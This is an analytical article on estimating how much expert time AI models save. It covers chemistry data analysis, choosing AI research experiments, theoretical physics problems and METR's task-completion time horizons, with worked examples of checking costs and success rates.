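Given a contract laboratory's raw files for one sample and a short prompt, Claude Opus 5 returned the NMR results in 23 minutes and the LC-MS results in 19, working on both at once. It measured the purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory had measured 96.33%. Anthropic mentions three different human times:

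| Human reference | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical analysis by hand | 30–60 minutes per sample | A general estimate of a chemist's work |
| The laboratory's records | About 2 minutes per NMR spectrum | Hands-on processing only |
| The laboratory's finished report | 4 days after the first measurement | Everything, including waiting and work on other samples |

The measured time saving depends on which human time is used for comparison. Suppose a chemist needs one minute to send the files and nine to check the answer. Compared with the general estimate, she saves between 67% and 83% of her time. If her laboratory is as practised as this one, she spends ten minutes to avoid two minutes of NMR processing, plus however long the LC-MS data would have taken her. Compared with the four-day report, the model looks hundreds of times faster, but most of those four days were not spent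 on the analysis.

In a follow-up test on the same compound, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared, when only two had. It corrected the error itself, but a chemist responsible for the result would still want to check the peaks. The comparison also covers only one sample, which isn't enough to estimate the success rate that the calculation needs.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* has a much better human baseline. Its 24 experts and 20 models each received a research problem in AI, such as how to select training data, and tried to get the best score by proposing experiments. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. A separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for both the experts and the models, so that the comparison would depend on the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

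Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a processor made for AI, within 120 hours of clock time. The main result is a *compute multiplier*, which is 2 if a model needs 20 processor hours to reach the final score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically matched the best expert after about 17 processor hours.

This multiplier measures savings in computing time. A researcher who let Opus 5.5 choose the experiments would spend less time waiting for them to run, but the multiplier doesn't include the time she would need to describe the problem or review the conclusions. The study's costs give a rough idea of the human work involved. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, so the average attempt took at most about 77 paid hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, assuming the model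 needs no supervision.

The models could work without supervision more easily than usual because every task came with a quick and reliable score. For four tasks, the researchers removed the score and let the models work out how to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had kept their scores, and the model's multiplier would probably have been higher if they had also worked without them. In the attempts that the researchers read, the best experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored improvements smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so a scientist who received its conclusions might have to run the repeats herself.

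The choice of measure also affects how fast the models seem to be improving. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of the computing time used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

### Solving physics problems

On one recent test of theoretical physics, the models' answers were nearly always right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, most of which required adapting a known method to a new case. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex tool with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. These scores come from a single attempt at the full set by each agent.

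The paper estimates, without having timed a group of experts, that a world expert without AI would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and that specialists in neighbouring areas would need considerably longer. For one problem, about black holes, a physicist took roughly a day to adapt his own calculation from the original paper, while the estimate for other qualified experts is several days. The time saved by a correct answer could therefore range from a day to most of a week, depending on the physicist.

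The study measures whether the final number is correct. With a success rate of 98%, repairing wrong answers would add little time, and the saving would depend almost entirely on how long checking takes. Suppose a problem takes a physicist eight hours by hand and half an hour to write down. If she can test the answer in two hours, for example by trying a simpler case with a known solution, she spends about 2.7 hours in total and saves two-thirds of her time. If she trusts only a full calculation of her own, she saves no time.

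Checking was difficult even for the people who had set the problems. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the reference solutions. After the experts corrected those solutions, they found that Astra's answers were right. A physicist who disagrees with the model can no longer assume that the model is wrong, and finding the mistake takes time.

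The study also leaves out the early part of a physicist's work. Somebody had already chosen a question, turned it into a well-defined calculation and, where necessary, supplied numerical values so that software could grade the answer. Chandra and colleagues add that, in their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related but easier problem when the original is too hard.

### METR's time horizon

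METR uses human times in another way, as a measure of how difficult a task is. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled people's time, at which it succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation starts with an estimate of how long a human expert needs for each task. The model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to their length. The curve has the form

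chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k determines how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The model's own running time doesn't appear in the formula. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are also improving at designing evaluations, which takes more judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

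### Why a 27-hour horizon does not save 27 hours

The model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon. If an expert gave it many 27-hour tasks and redid every failure by hand, she would save at most 13.5 hours per task on average, even if instructing the model and checking its work took no time.

The next table adds the time spent instructing the model, checking its work and redoing failures. It assumes that instructing and checking together take a fifth of the time the task would take by hand, that the expert redoes failed tasks completely, and that k is 1. METR's fitted curves may be steeper or flatter than this value of k implies.

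| Time by hand | Model succeeds | Average time saved | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes | 98% | 26 minutes | 78% |
| 3 hours | 90% | 2.1 hours | 70% |
| 6¾ hours | 80% | 4.1 hours | 60% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 8.1 hours | 30% |
| 81 hours | 25% | 4.1 hours | 5% |

The expert would save about eight hours on a 27-hour task, and more if failed work were still useful. For example, if she could repair a failure in a quarter of the time, she would save about 18 hours.

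An 80% success rate is far too low for some work. METR (2026) warned that when mistakes are serious and hard to detect, a task is only worth handing over if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. With the curve assumed here, that would restrict the model to tasks of about half an hour. METR also pointed out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a model can take over. An expert who has to step in twice instead of four times saves no time if each problem now takes her twice as long to sort out. To turn a horizon into a speed-up, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

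#### How certain are the human times?

The 27 hours is an estimate that depends on uncertain human times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how METR set those times for its main collection of 189 tasks. METR took the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, but only 61% of people's attempts succeeded. Nobody succeeded on 79 of the tasks, so for those METR relied on a forecast by someone familiar with the task. Leaving failed attempts out of the average probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The failure rate also means that "redo it by hand" is optimistic, since the expert might fail too.

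In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much these problems matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could become anything from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

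Long tasks have caused the most measurement problems. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) released in January took eight hours or longer. When Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that the interval was wide because there were few long tasks and their human times were often guesses. The longer tasks added in November address the shortage, but they are also the most expensive to time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) adds that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 13 hours to 27 may be a larger or smaller advance than going from one hour to two.

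#### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring and need little outside knowledge, and models do worse on messier work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at a success rate of 80%, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are very rough, because he inferred the longer horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of testing the models, and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

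Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The calculation above would count that as a success rate of zero. But if an employee could bring a model's draft up to standard in three hours, and would need ten to write it from scratch, the model would still save seven hours.
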